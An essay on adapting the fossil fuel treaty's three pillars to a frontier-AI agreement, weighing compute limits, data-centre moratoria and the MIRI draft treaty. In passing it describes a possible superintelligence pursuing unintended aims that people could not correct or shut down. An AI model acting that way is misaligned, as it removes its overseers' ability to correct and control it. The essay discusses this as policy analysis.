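# Applying the Fossil Fuel Treaty's Three Pillars to an Agreement on Frontier AI

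## The fossil fuel treaty's three pillars and the nuclear treaty behind them

The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty is a proposed international agreement under which countries would stop opening new coal, oil and gas extraction, wind down existing extraction, and help the workers and countries that lose income as a result. Its supporters call these commitments the three pillars. Two researchers at the University of Sussex took the pillars in 2019 from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the nuclear NPT), and a campaign called the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative has since brought the idea to governments.

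The same structure could in principle apply to frontier AI, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Some researchers and campaigners want an international agreement to halt or limit such models. Its drafters would face questions that the fossil fuel campaign has worked on for years: what to stop, what to do about the existing stock, which countries should move first, and what to offer those who lose. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a draft that applies the three pillars to AI, so anyone who wants one has to extrapolate from the fossil fuel documents and from separate proposals to halt AI development.

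### What each pillar would require

The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Why We Need a Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2023), a briefing for governments, describes the three pillars most plainly. The first pillar, non-proliferation, would end all new exploration and production of coal, oil and gas, but would not restrict projects that are already producing. The second pillar, fair phase-out, would reduce existing production at the pace needed to limit global warming to 1.5°C. Wealthy countries would go fastest because they have more capacity to change and more responsibility for past emissions. The third pillar, global just transition, would support every country, worker and community in leaving fossil fuels by widening access to renewable energy and helping to build other industries.

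The wording of the pillars is not settled. Amnesty International (2026), which backs the treaty, lists just transition first and describes non-proliferation as creating the conditions for an end to expansion. That is a weaker commitment than ending expansion, because a government could spend years creating those conditions without refusing a drilling licence.

All three pillars concern supply, which is unusual in climate policy. Governments mostly try to reduce demand. They tax or cap emissions, subsidise alternatives, and expect producers to extract less as customers buy less. The initiative objects that this leaves production plans untouched. The 2015 Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels. When the initiative wrote its briefing, governments were planning to extract enough by 2030 to cause more than double the emissions compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C, and the capacity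 already in operation was enough to exceed that limit. Staying within it would have required production to fall by at least 6% a year between 2020 and 2030, a total cut of nearly half.

An argument about what the initiative calls lock-in underlies these numbers. A new mine or pipeline lasts for decades. Once it is built, its owners want their money back, its workers want to keep their jobs and a finance ministry counts on the revenue, so all of them have reason to resist closure. Refusing permission beforehand is easier because fewer people depend on a project that hasn't been built.

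*Towards a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty* (Newell and Simms, 2019), which proposed the three pillars, adds that inspectors can check supply more easily than emissions. Extraction happens at a fairly small number of large sites that satellites can see, and firms already measure the coal and oil they produce because they pay tax on it. This doesn't justify dropping demand-side policy. Michael Poland, the initiative's campaign director, told Sierra for *What Is the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty?* that the world has to cut "with both arms of the scissors", meaning supply and demand together.

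Limits on supply can also backfire. If owners of oil expect a ban, they may pump faster while they still can, an effect that the economist Hans-Werner Sinn named the green paradox. Newell and Simms reply that a credible limit would also make people expect high fuel prices, which would draw investment into alternatives and reduce consumption. They also propose that the first countries to close their coal mines do so only if the countries closing theirs later hold production steady in the meantime. Both replies seem sound if the limit is credible and most producers have joined the treaty, but a treaty in its first years would probably meet neither condition.

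### The nuclear bargain and its fossil fuel copy

The nuclear NPT divided the world into five recognised nuclear-armed states and everyone else. In what Newell and Simms describe as its basic bargain, the states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear states promised to share technology for civil nuclear energy and to restrain the growth of their own arsenals. Diplomats usually sort these undertakings into non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use, the three pillars that Newell and Simms carried over to fossil fuels. *The Global Just Transition Pillar of the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the initiative's briefing on the third pillar, also says that the structure draws on the analogy of the nuclear treaty.

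| Pillar | Nuclear NPT | Newell and Simms | Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Non-proliferation: states without nuclear weapons do not acquire them | No exploitation of new reserves | Non-proliferation: no new exploration or production |
| Second | Disarmament: nuclear-armed states work towards giving up their arsenals | Managed decline of existing mines, wells and infrastructure | Fair phase-out: existing production falls, in rich countries fastest |
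| Third | Peaceful use: access to civil nuclear technology | Finance and technology for clean energy in poorer countries | Global just transition: support for countries, workers and communities |

Newell and Simms also borrowed procedures from the nuclear treaty. That treaty relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, to establish what each country holds. Newell and Simms want the International Energy Agency or a UN body to do a similar stocktake of fossil fuel reserves, so that negotiators know what each country would be giving up by leaving its share in the ground. The Global Registry of Fossil Fuels, a public database of production and reserves that opened in 2022, is already a rough version of this stocktake. The nuclear treaty's members review it every five years, and the fossil fuel treaty's members would also hold regular reviews, revising the permitted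 amounts as climate science changes. The proposal also includes the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection, which any member can demand if it suspects another of cheating.

The fossil fuel treaty differs from the nuclear treaty in several ways, most of all in who already has what it restricts. Few states had nuclear weapons in 1968, whereas Newell and Simms concede that most countries already have at least some fossil fuel reserves, though in very unequal amounts. They also recognize the political consequences. The most powerful countries had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop others from getting them, so the first pillar of the nuclear treaty served their interests. A ban on new extraction would require powerful producers to restrain themselves. Newell and Simms suggest that such countries might still want a treaty, to stop others from free-riding on the restraint they have already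 promised. Only a country that has made such promises and means to keep them would have this motive. Newell and Simms list New Zealand, France, Belize and Costa Rica as having recently stopped new oil exploration, but none of these is a major oil producer.

The fossil fuel treaty would also reverse the order of sacrifice by putting the heaviest early duties on rich countries. Under the nuclear treaty, the states without weapons gave something up at once, while the nuclear states accepted a vaguer duty to negotiate about disarmament. Newell and Simms propose three criteria for deciding who goes first: income per head, current emissions from burning a country's own reserves, and its historical emissions. They think these criteria point first to Russia and the members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries. Large emerging economies such as China, India, Brazil and Indonesia would follow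 on longer timetables, and most other countries later still. Newell and Simms would begin with coal, because it is the most carbon-intensive fuel and only about nine countries have significant coal industries.

The third pillars of the two treaties are alike mostly in name. The nuclear treaty offered peaceful use of the technology it restricted. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could have reactors, but the machines that enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a weapon. The fossil fuel treaty offers a substitute instead. A country that gives up coal gets help with solar and wind power, which can't be used to produce coal. The drafters of an AI agreement would have to choose between these two designs or mix them, and their choice would affect how much the third pillar might undermine the first.

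The third pillar has also grown. In the 2019 article, it covered technology and money for poorer countries, while retraining and severance pay for miners came under the second pillar, as part of managing decline. *Towards a Fossil Fuel Treaty* (Newell, 2021) kept the nuclear names for all three pillars but moved retraining into the third. *Building a fossil fuel non-proliferation treaty* (Newell, van Asselt and Daley, 2022) then replaced the nuclear names with ending expansion, phasing out fossil fuels and a global just transition. The third pillar now includes two different promises, to support poorer countries and to help people who will lose their livelihoods.

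Newell and Simms say they are more interested in the nuclear treaty's structure and the speed of its negotiation than in its effectiveness. They note that disarmament has been slow and that states can easily withdraw. Governments concluded the treaty in about three years at the height of the Cold War, but its strongest sponsors were the states that gained most from it, and a fossil fuel treaty has no equivalent sponsor. Newell later expected the fossil fuel treaty to take longer.

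Newell also argued that the fossil fuel treaty could start with a small group of countries and draw others in later. States without nuclear weapons led the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the initiative cites it as proof that a treaty need not wait for the major players. But the nuclear-armed states have stayed outside that treaty and kept their arsenals, so the example also shows the limits of proceeding without them.

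### Where the treaty stands at the end of 2026

The campaign has grown quickly this year. In April 2026, 18 countries were taking part in discussions on a treaty and another ten sent observers, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Coalition of countries call for Santa Marta Conference to recognise need* (2026). By 22 November, the initiative was describing a bloc of 30 nations, all in the Global South, in its statement on the UN climate talks in Antalya, *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported that those talks had just ended without agreement on a proposed pact, and that finance was among the disputes. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı*, named Kenya, Ghana, Nepal, Panama, Guatemala and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines among the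 latest to join. It also wrote that the 30 had signed the treaty, which is incorrect because there is no treaty to sign yet.

The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Progress* page lists five phases and places the campaign in the one for building a bloc of first-mover countries. A formal mandate to negotiate comes next, then one to two years of negotiations, then ratification and monitoring. So there is no agreed treaty text, and there seems to be no official draft either.

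The nearest thing to one is *Treaty Options Papers*, a set of six papers on legal design by Derler, van Asselt and colleagues. They cover scope, principles, commitments, transparency, compliance and ways to start negotiations, and they lay out choices and precedents from other treaties without recommending any. The options for commitments, for example, range from an outright ban on new mines and fields to production targets that each country sets for itself. Those for compliance range from helping a country that is falling behind to imposing trade sanctions on it. Two treaties built from opposite ends of these ranges would have little in common apart from the pillars.

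In July 2027, Tuvalu and Ireland will host a second conference on moving away from fossil fuels. The first took place in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026. On its *COP31* page, the initiative describes the Santa Marta process as the place where the bloc can advance a formal negotiating mandate. But the conference includes more than the bloc. According to IISD's *Summary report, 28–29 April 2026* (2026), some states and some civil society and Indigenous leaders believe the process could start talks on a treaty, one of many solutions being discussed there.

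Colombia shows how fragile support for the treaty can be. It was the largest fossil fuel producer in the treaty bloc when it offered to host the first conference, and its president at the time, Gustavo Petro, had stopped awarding new oil and gas exploration contracts. His successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 promising to revive exploration. Colombia has since withdrawn from the wider Santa Marta coalition, according to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). A binding treaty is supposed to make such reversals harder, but it would not make them much harder if it allowed easy withdrawal, as the nuclear treaty does.

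The template is therefore untested. No government has had to follow the three pillars as applied to fossil fuels, and no negotiation has shown whether large producers would accept them. The nuclear treaty has been in force for more than half a century, but powerful states gained from its first pillar, so its record is little evidence of how a treaty would fare if that pillar went against their interests.

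### The AI terms a drafter needs

Developing a modern AI model is like writing a cookbook in an enormous test kitchen, where cooks make millions of dishes, compare each with a good example and adjust the recipes slightly every time. This whole process corresponds to a *training run*, the computation that produces a model or improves an existing one. The ovens and the hours they run correspond to *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. One stir of a spoon corresponds to one *FLOP*, a single arithmetic operation on a computer.

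People measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP, so a legal limit on size would be a limit on that total. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly what a good AI chip can do, and a developer runs 100,000 of them for 100 days. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total at full speed would be 10^15 × 10^5 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Chips run below full speed in real training runs, so the true total would be perhaps a third to a half of that.

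The finished cookbook corresponds to the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The test kitchen cost a fortune, but a copy of the book costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and an oven can cook from it. Likewise, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. Cooking dinner from the book corresponds to *inference*, running a trained model to do work. An editor may also add techniques to the printed book and correct dishes that went wrong. This corresponds to *post-training*, further training that makes an existing model more capable or changes its behaviour, often using much less compute than the original run.

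Model weights differ from a recipe in an important way, because nobody can yet read them to see what they will produce, except in small part. Developers learn what a model does mainly by running it and watching. They shape its behaviour with more training, but cannot fully predict the results.

Much of the case for limiting frontier AI starts from this gap. Several companies are openly trying to build *superintelligence*, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. If such a system pursued aims its makers did not intend, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and some researchers think human extinction would then be likely. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that holds this view, published a model treaty to prevent superintelligence. Others worry more about how people would use very capable models, for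 example to build weapons, break into computer systems or seize power irreversibly. Opponents of a limit answer that the worst of these dangers are speculative, that a halt would delay real gains in medicine and science, and that the countries least willing to obey a treaty would benefit most from it.

For those who do want a limit, rules on how people may use a model can come too late. Once many people have copies of the weights, a ban on misuse must be enforced against all of them, whereas only a few developers have enough chips to break a ban on training. The case for refusing a drilling licence instead of policing every exhaust pipe is similar. But it is much less clear what should count as the AI equivalent of drilling, because the product is a file that its owner can copy, run and improve.

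## Choosing what counts as extraction and production in AI

A ban on new extraction and a phase-out of existing production both need a definition of what companies extract or produce. For fossil fuels, much of that definition comes from the physical supply chain. A company explores and finds a deposit, and the part it could profitably extract is its reserve. It then develops a mine or field and sells the output to buyers who burn it. Derler and colleagues leave open which links a treaty should cover, from exploration and finance to trade and consumption. Governments already control the early links through permits, however. A document from the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, describes a worldwide moratorium on new reserves as an end to both exploration licences and the consents that companies need to develop what they find.

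AI seems to have rough counterparts for most of these links. Research into better methods resembles exploration. Starting a new training run, or building the data centre for it, resembles opening a field. The finished weights resemble output, and running the model (inference) resembles combustion, because both use the product.

Fossil fuel reserves have no good counterpart in AI. Newell and Simms quote Mark Campanale of the think tank Carbon Tracker, who said that the fossil fuel industry knows its future production with some certainty, often decades in advance. An AI developer can't list the models it might train in 2040, let alone say what they will be able to do. So negotiators could not start with a register of the models each country would forgo.

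Oil and AI also cause harm at different points. Oil does most of its damage to the climate when people burn it. People misuse AI during inference, but a thief can steal weights that nobody is running, and a system its developers can't control might do damage during training or testing. Both of these risks are reasons to restrict an early link.

### Why a model is unlike a barrel

Oil can be burned only once, and every barrel pumped leaves less in the field, but a model's weights work as well as before after being used or copied. If a model had a trillion weights stored at one byte each, they would fill one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second would copy them in about 13 minutes.

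If companies stop opening oil fields, production eventually falls as the old fields run down. The first pillar of the fossil fuel treaty would therefore contribute to the second pillar's goal of reducing production. But a ban on new frontier models would leave the existing ones as capable as ever, and their owners could run more copies each year as they bought more chips. Chips are the part of AI most like an oil field, since they fail or become uneconomic after some years.

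Unlike a mine, chips can also change function. A developer can train a model on a set of chips, use them to serve customers the next day, and later return them to training. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example together perform 10^20 operations a second. If their owner switched them from serving customers to training, they would reach 10^25 FLOP, a threshold regulators already use to identify large models, in 28 hours at full speed. At realistic speeds it would take two to four days, provided the connections between the chips were fast enough for training. A treaty that allows a large stock of chips for inference therefore also leaves their owners able to train large models.

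### Four candidates for "new" and three for "existing"

A usable definition must name something that inspectors can see and count, that has an identifiable owner, and that a government can stop. The table applies these tests to seven candidates. The first four could define new extraction, and the last three could define existing production.

| Candidate | Nearest fossil counterpart | Seen and counted? | Owned and stopped? | What it misses |
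|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run above a set size | New field | Hard to see from outside; developers' records give the FLOP | One developer, often on rented chips; easiest to stop before it starts | Smaller runs that use better methods; all use of existing models |
| New large data centre | New field | Easy to see; countable in megawatts | Known site owner, less obvious tenants; needs permits and a grid connection | Training in data centres that already exist |
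| New AI chips | New drilling rigs | Countable at a few factories | A few makers, then many buyers; stoppable at the factory | Chips already sold |
| Research into better methods | Exploration | Mostly invisible; no unit to count | Ideas spread beyond their owners; very hard to stop | Bigger runs with known methods |
| Running deployed models | Combustion | Large services can count requests; private use is hidden | Anyone with weights and chips; stoppable at large services | Training, and copies that people run privately |
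| Installed chips | Working rigs | Large clusters are visible; a full count needs a registry | Many owners; a government can seal or remove them | Weights, which somebody can run elsewhere |
| Weights | Stored output | Models are countable, copies are not | Developer owns them, others may hold copies; stoppable only while copies are few | Copies that nobody has declared |

The training run is the stage closest to what a treaty on frontier AI would try to prevent. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue for limiting the compute used in training, though they accept that compute measures danger only indirectly. They prefer a compute limit to tests of what models can do because it applies before the model exists, and because tests miss failures that nobody has thought to look for. The European Union's AI Act has a FLOP threshold,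 as did a former US executive order, but both were written to trigger extra duties, not a ban. The main weakness of a limit on training is that violations are hard to see, since from outside, a building full of chips training a model looks much like one serving customers.

A data centre is far easier to find, but its size is a weaker guide to what happens inside. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, a site just under 20 megawatts (a common threshold in American proposals) could hold about 13,000 chips. Those chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in roughly three weeks. A company could also replace the chips in an old building with faster ones and do more training with the same power supply.

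Restricting new chips would avoid some of these problems because only a few companies can manufacture the most advanced ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production quotas, a global registry, and checks on who buys chips and where they end up. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, to varying degrees, since 2022. Export controls affect who has the chips, but limiting how many exist would require a quota. Either measure would also come after companies had installed many chips.

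Research is the hardest to restrict because a few people can develop an important idea without a large facility, and anyone who reads about it can then use it. But better methods let developers train equally capable models with less compute, so a treaty that doesn't restrict research has to keep adjusting its other limits.

One candidate for existing production is running deployed models. Companies already measure this because they charge customers by use, and Newell and Simms see the same advantage in coal and oil, which are also already measured. But cutting use takes away what people value about AI before it removes any capability. The definition could also easily be too narrow. If it covered only public services, a developer could close its service and still run its best model internally to write code or help design a successor.

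Installed chips are a better measure of what a country could do, but they are as prone to lock-in as mines and pipelines, so their owners would resist retiring them. The same chips also run weather models and ordinary AI that nobody wants to ban.

Weights make a frontier model dangerous or useful, and governments have tried to control them. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the new administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A phase-out would have to go further than export licences and require weights to be deleted. Inspectors could watch a company erase a drive, but they could not prove that no other copies existed, and an open-weight model would certainly have others.

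### What American data-centre moratoria restrict

New data centres are the only one of the seven candidates that American governments are now blocking. The movement to restrict them was small and mostly local in 2025. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had recorded 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later, counting ordinary regulations as well as moratoria. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026), citing CNBC and Bloomberg, reports that 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on the ballot in ten states in November 2026, and that only one town voted in favour of data centres.

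Most of the statewide attempts have stalled. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) lists moratorium bills in 14 states as of June. Four applied only to data centres of 100 megawatts or more, Virginia's applied to those of 1 megawatt or more, and four set no size threshold. Wisconsin's was unusual in covering the operation of existing data centres, so it comes closest to a second-pillar measure. Maine's legislature passed a freeze on data centres above 20 megawatts until late 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it had no exemption for a project at a former mill.

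On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered state environmental regulators to pause permits for new or expanded data centres of 50 megawatts or more while officials study their effects. *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (Beveridge & Diamond, 2026) explains that the order does not affect local permits or most applications that were already complete. The order also exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. An AI treaty could not copy the research exemption, because a developer could describe almost any training run as research. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium in June, and *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reported on 2 December that a stricter law was still on its way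 to Hochul's desk.

Other states have withheld different permissions. Texas halted new grid connections for data centres pending an audit by its grid operator, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium on New Data* (2026) reports that Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, told regulators in October to stop approving air and water permits for new and expanded data centres until July 2027. So governments can block large data centres with powers they already have, much as they can refuse a drilling licence.

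But these state and local measures are mostly about power, water and land. New York's study covers energy demand, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. Maine's bill would have had a council examine the grid, electricity bills, air and water, according to The Star's *A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026). Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that November's voters worried about energy bills and land use, and also about AI's economic impact.

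A moratorium can achieve these aims without reducing AI risk at all. If a company moves its planned data centre from New York to another state, New Yorkers keep their water and the company trains the same model. The company could also stay and win local support. According to an article in Resources, a magazine on energy and environmental policy, oil and gas producers usually have local support because they bring jobs and public revenue. The article advises data-centre developers to offer comparable benefits. Campaigners for an AI treaty may find allies among opponents of data centres, but they will probably lose some of them once a developer brings its own power plant and pays enough tax.

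The main exception is a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate in March. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill's findings include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. A House version followed in June, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them.

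The Senate bill counts a site as an AI data centre if a company develops or runs AI models there "at scale", which the bill does not define. It also counts any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The bill would stop construction and upgrading, including work already under way. Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws on several subjects, including government review of AI products before release, protection of workers and electricity bills, and local consent to new sites. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. Its definition of hardware covers almost any product with an integrated circuit, so customs officers would have to establish how the buyer intended to use it.

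Even this bill would be of little help to an AI inspector. The Energy Department would have to report every quarter on each data centre's water, noise, cooling chemicals and wages, among other things, but not on the number of chips or the models trained there.

### One company under seven definitions

Suppose a company builds a 150-megawatt data centre with 100,000 new chips, trains a frontier model there for 100 days, improves it with post-training and then serves it to customers. The table below covers each act separately, as if the company had lawfully completed the earlier ones. The entries for the three kinds of existing production apply once the phase-out is complete.

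| What the treaty restricts | Build | Train | Improve | Serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a set size | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on whether the extra FLOP count as a new run or add to the old total | Allowed |
| New large data centres | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| New AI chips | Building allowed, new chips forbidden | Allowed on old chips | Allowed on old chips | Allowed on old chips |
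| Research into better methods | Allowed | Allowed with known methods | Allowed with known methods | Allowed |
| Running deployed models | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if running the model during post-training doesn't count | Forbidden |
| Installed chips | Allowed, but the building stays empty | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Frontier weights | Allowed | Forbidden in effect, because training produces weights | Forbidden | Forbidden |

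If the treaty restricted only new data centres, the company could rent chips in somebody else's building and do everything else on its list. If it restricted only training runs, the company could finish the building, fill it with chips and run existing models there. It could then train a frontier model soon after its government left the treaty, or before then if it thought inspectors would not notice.

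For the first pillar, a drafter would probably do best to ban the training run itself, and to track chips and data centres so that inspectors can find banned runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose something close to this, although they concede that some of the necessary tools, particularly limits built into the chips, are not ready. No option works as well for the second pillar. A drafter who mainly fears the misuse of today's models would want to control weights and inference, while one who mainly fears the next model would want to retire the chips that could train it, and would have to accept losing a lot of harmless computing.

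## Drafting the first pillar: a ban on new frontier training

Climate campaigners have a well-developed argument for banning new projects before tackling existing ones. *No new fossil fuel projects* (Green, Bois von Kursk and Pye, 2024), published in Science, sets it out. The paper compares the oil and gas fields that companies had already opened or were developing with the demand in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, and does the same for coal and gas power stations. Existing capacity was enough in the vast majority of scenarios. If the world kept its climate promises, it could therefore refuse new projects without running short of energy.

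They also rely on a more specific version of the argument about lock-in. Once a company has paid for a mine, it gains by running the mine for as long as the coal sells for more than it costs to dig up, even if the company never recovers its investment. Foreign investors can often bring claims against a government that cuts the profits of a working project, but they have no comparable claim when the government rejects an application.

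The AI version of this rule would ban training new frontier models. Only some of the reasons for the original rule support this ban.

### Which reasons carry over to AI

The best argument for a ban is that it starts at once. A government that promises to phase out coal by 2050 can leave the work to its successors, whereas one that promises to stop issuing licences has to act now, and voters can see whether it does. The same would be true of a promise to allow no more frontier training. Green and colleagues add that norms spread best as simple demands to stop something harmful. Such a demand is harder to make for AI, because "frontier training" needs a number or a test to define it, while everyone knows what a new coal mine is.

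A ban on frontier training would be harder to check than a ban on new drilling. Governments issue drilling licences in public, so journalists and campaigners can do much of the monitoring. Nobody needs a licence to train a model, so an AI ban would need inspectors inside data centres, which is a lot more to ask of a country than publishing licences.

The argument about sunk investment applies only partly to a training ban. AI developers buy chips before they train a model on them, so a ban would reduce the value of something they already own. They could recover part of their money by using the chips to serve existing models, but they would probably still lobby to protect their investment, as the owner of a working mine would. Each new data centre gives them more to defend, which is a reason to act early.

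AI also has no equivalent of the 1.5°C scenarios. Nobody has worked out how much AI the world needs, so whether today's models are enough is a matter of opinion. A translator may be content with them while a biologist is waiting for better ones.

Model weights are easy to copy, which is a reason to stop AI training early that doesn't apply to coal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires far more intrusive monitoring. Their paper contains the MIRI draft agreement, the fullest existing treaty text for a ban on training.

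### How the MIRI draft agreement limits training

The agreement bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No court could apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so in practice the ban depends on the agreed training limits. Anyone who trains above those limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they were doing.

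Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Models that existed before the agreement have a tighter limit, because many already exceed the main one. Any further training of such a model counts as post-training, and no post-training run may exceed 10^23 FLOP. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is a thousandth of the original compute, enough to correct and update the model but probably not to transform it.

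Suppose a group of Brazilian hospitals wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. To get approval, it would have to report its code, data and estimated FLOP to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The hospitals could use only training methods on an approved list. The inspectorate could ask for copies of the unfinished model and stop the run if it saw something worrying.

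A separate article requires any group of AI chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. Owners would have 120 days to comply. They would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Chips in different places count as one group if fast connections link them, so owners cannot avoid the rule by spreading a cluster over several buildings.

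The numerical limits have stayed the same across drafts, but the approval procedure has changed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, already had the same FLOP limits and 16-chip threshold. But it gave power to a 15-member council, and a developer who heard nothing for 30 days could normally go ahead. The November 2025 draft replaced that council with one whose only initial members are the United States and China, and it requires explicit approval. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps these arrangements and all the limits.

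The agreement limits the compute used in each training run, but it doesn't say that successive runs on the same weights count toward one total. That gap would need closing before anyone signed. A developer could train an old model with just under 10^22 FLOP, report nothing, and do it again the next week. A lawyer might argue that the definition of a training run is broad enough to cover these runs as a single process, but it would be safer to limit the total compute used to train each model.

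### The limits in chips, days and dollars

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit number format and about twice as many in a less precise 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half of full speed, which they call realistic but optimistic, or about 10^15 operations a second per chip. At that rate, sixteen chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over a week. The table extends this calculation to other limits and larger clusters. The last column assumes an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent.

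| Training FLOP | Role of the number | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI: approval needed above this | 7 days | 3 hours | 2 minutes | $5,600 |
| 10^23 | MIRI: limit for post-training | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes | $56,000 |
| 10^24 | MIRI: limit for any run | 2 years | 12 days | 3 hours | $560,000 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's proposed limit, discussed below | 2,000 years | 32 years | 117 days | $560 million |

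The training limit would be weak without the chip limit. A company with 1,000 unmonitored H100s could exceed the training limit in under two weeks for less than $600,000. With 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, it would need two years. MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the chip limit would affect some computer science departments but few private individuals.

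The limit of 10^24 FLOP is well below the frontier. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is under the limit but would still have required approval. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the end of 2024, used three times the limit, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B used five times. GPT-4 used more than ten times the limit in 2023, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. The ban would let people keep running these models but not train new ones above the limit.

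### Whether 10^24 is too low

The agreement would ban many models that seem harmless. Millions of people have used models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP to write code, translate and study, and no catastrophe has followed. Scher and colleagues admit that the limit is below the level at which they expect danger, and that people would lose real benefits under the agreement.

They reply that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model. They want a wide margin because a limit set too low would deprive the world of some useful software, while one set too high might kill everyone. They also expect training methods to keep improving, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in a few years would be much more capable than one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. People would keep their existing models in the meantime, and the inspectorate could exempt safe uses. They cite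 as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so far below existing fleets that the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of large ships.

The naval comparison is weaker than it looks, because admirals in 1922 knew what a battleship could do. But the main argument holds if the chance of extinction is substantial and dangerous abilities could appear without much warning. Scher and colleagues assume a chance of around 10%. Someone who puts it at one in ten thousand, or who expects years of smaller accidents first, has good reason to prefer a higher limit that can be lowered quickly.

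A low limit would also leave American and Chinese companies with models far stronger than anything a newcomer could lawfully build. In this respect, the first pillar for AI would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than the fossil fuel treaty, since those who already have the restricted technology would keep their lead. That might help persuade the United States and China to join, but it would make the other two pillars matter more to everyone else.

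### Freezing the frontier where it is

A drafter who wants a less restrictive ban could set the limit at about the size of the largest existing runs. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) gives an example that limits training to 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and includes a register of runs above 10^25 FLOP. The example also limits the speed at which anyone may run a model to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do.

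If the ban covered only models stronger than those already on the market, it would win support much more easily. Nobody would have to explain why a new model is illegal when a stronger one is already available. Countries that are behind would be free to catch up, so they would have less reason to see the agreement as a cartel.

But a freeze of this kind would prohibit bigger projects while still allowing new ones. If 20 companies can each train a model with just under 10^27 FLOP, there could be 20 more frontier models, each built with the latest methods. The climate equivalent would be to allow any number of new coal mines as long as none was larger than the largest existing one. The freeze would also leave very little safety margin if the present frontier is already close to dangerous. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, notes that Anthropic kept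 its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because the model could carry out cyberattacks. A freeze at that level would let others build similar models.
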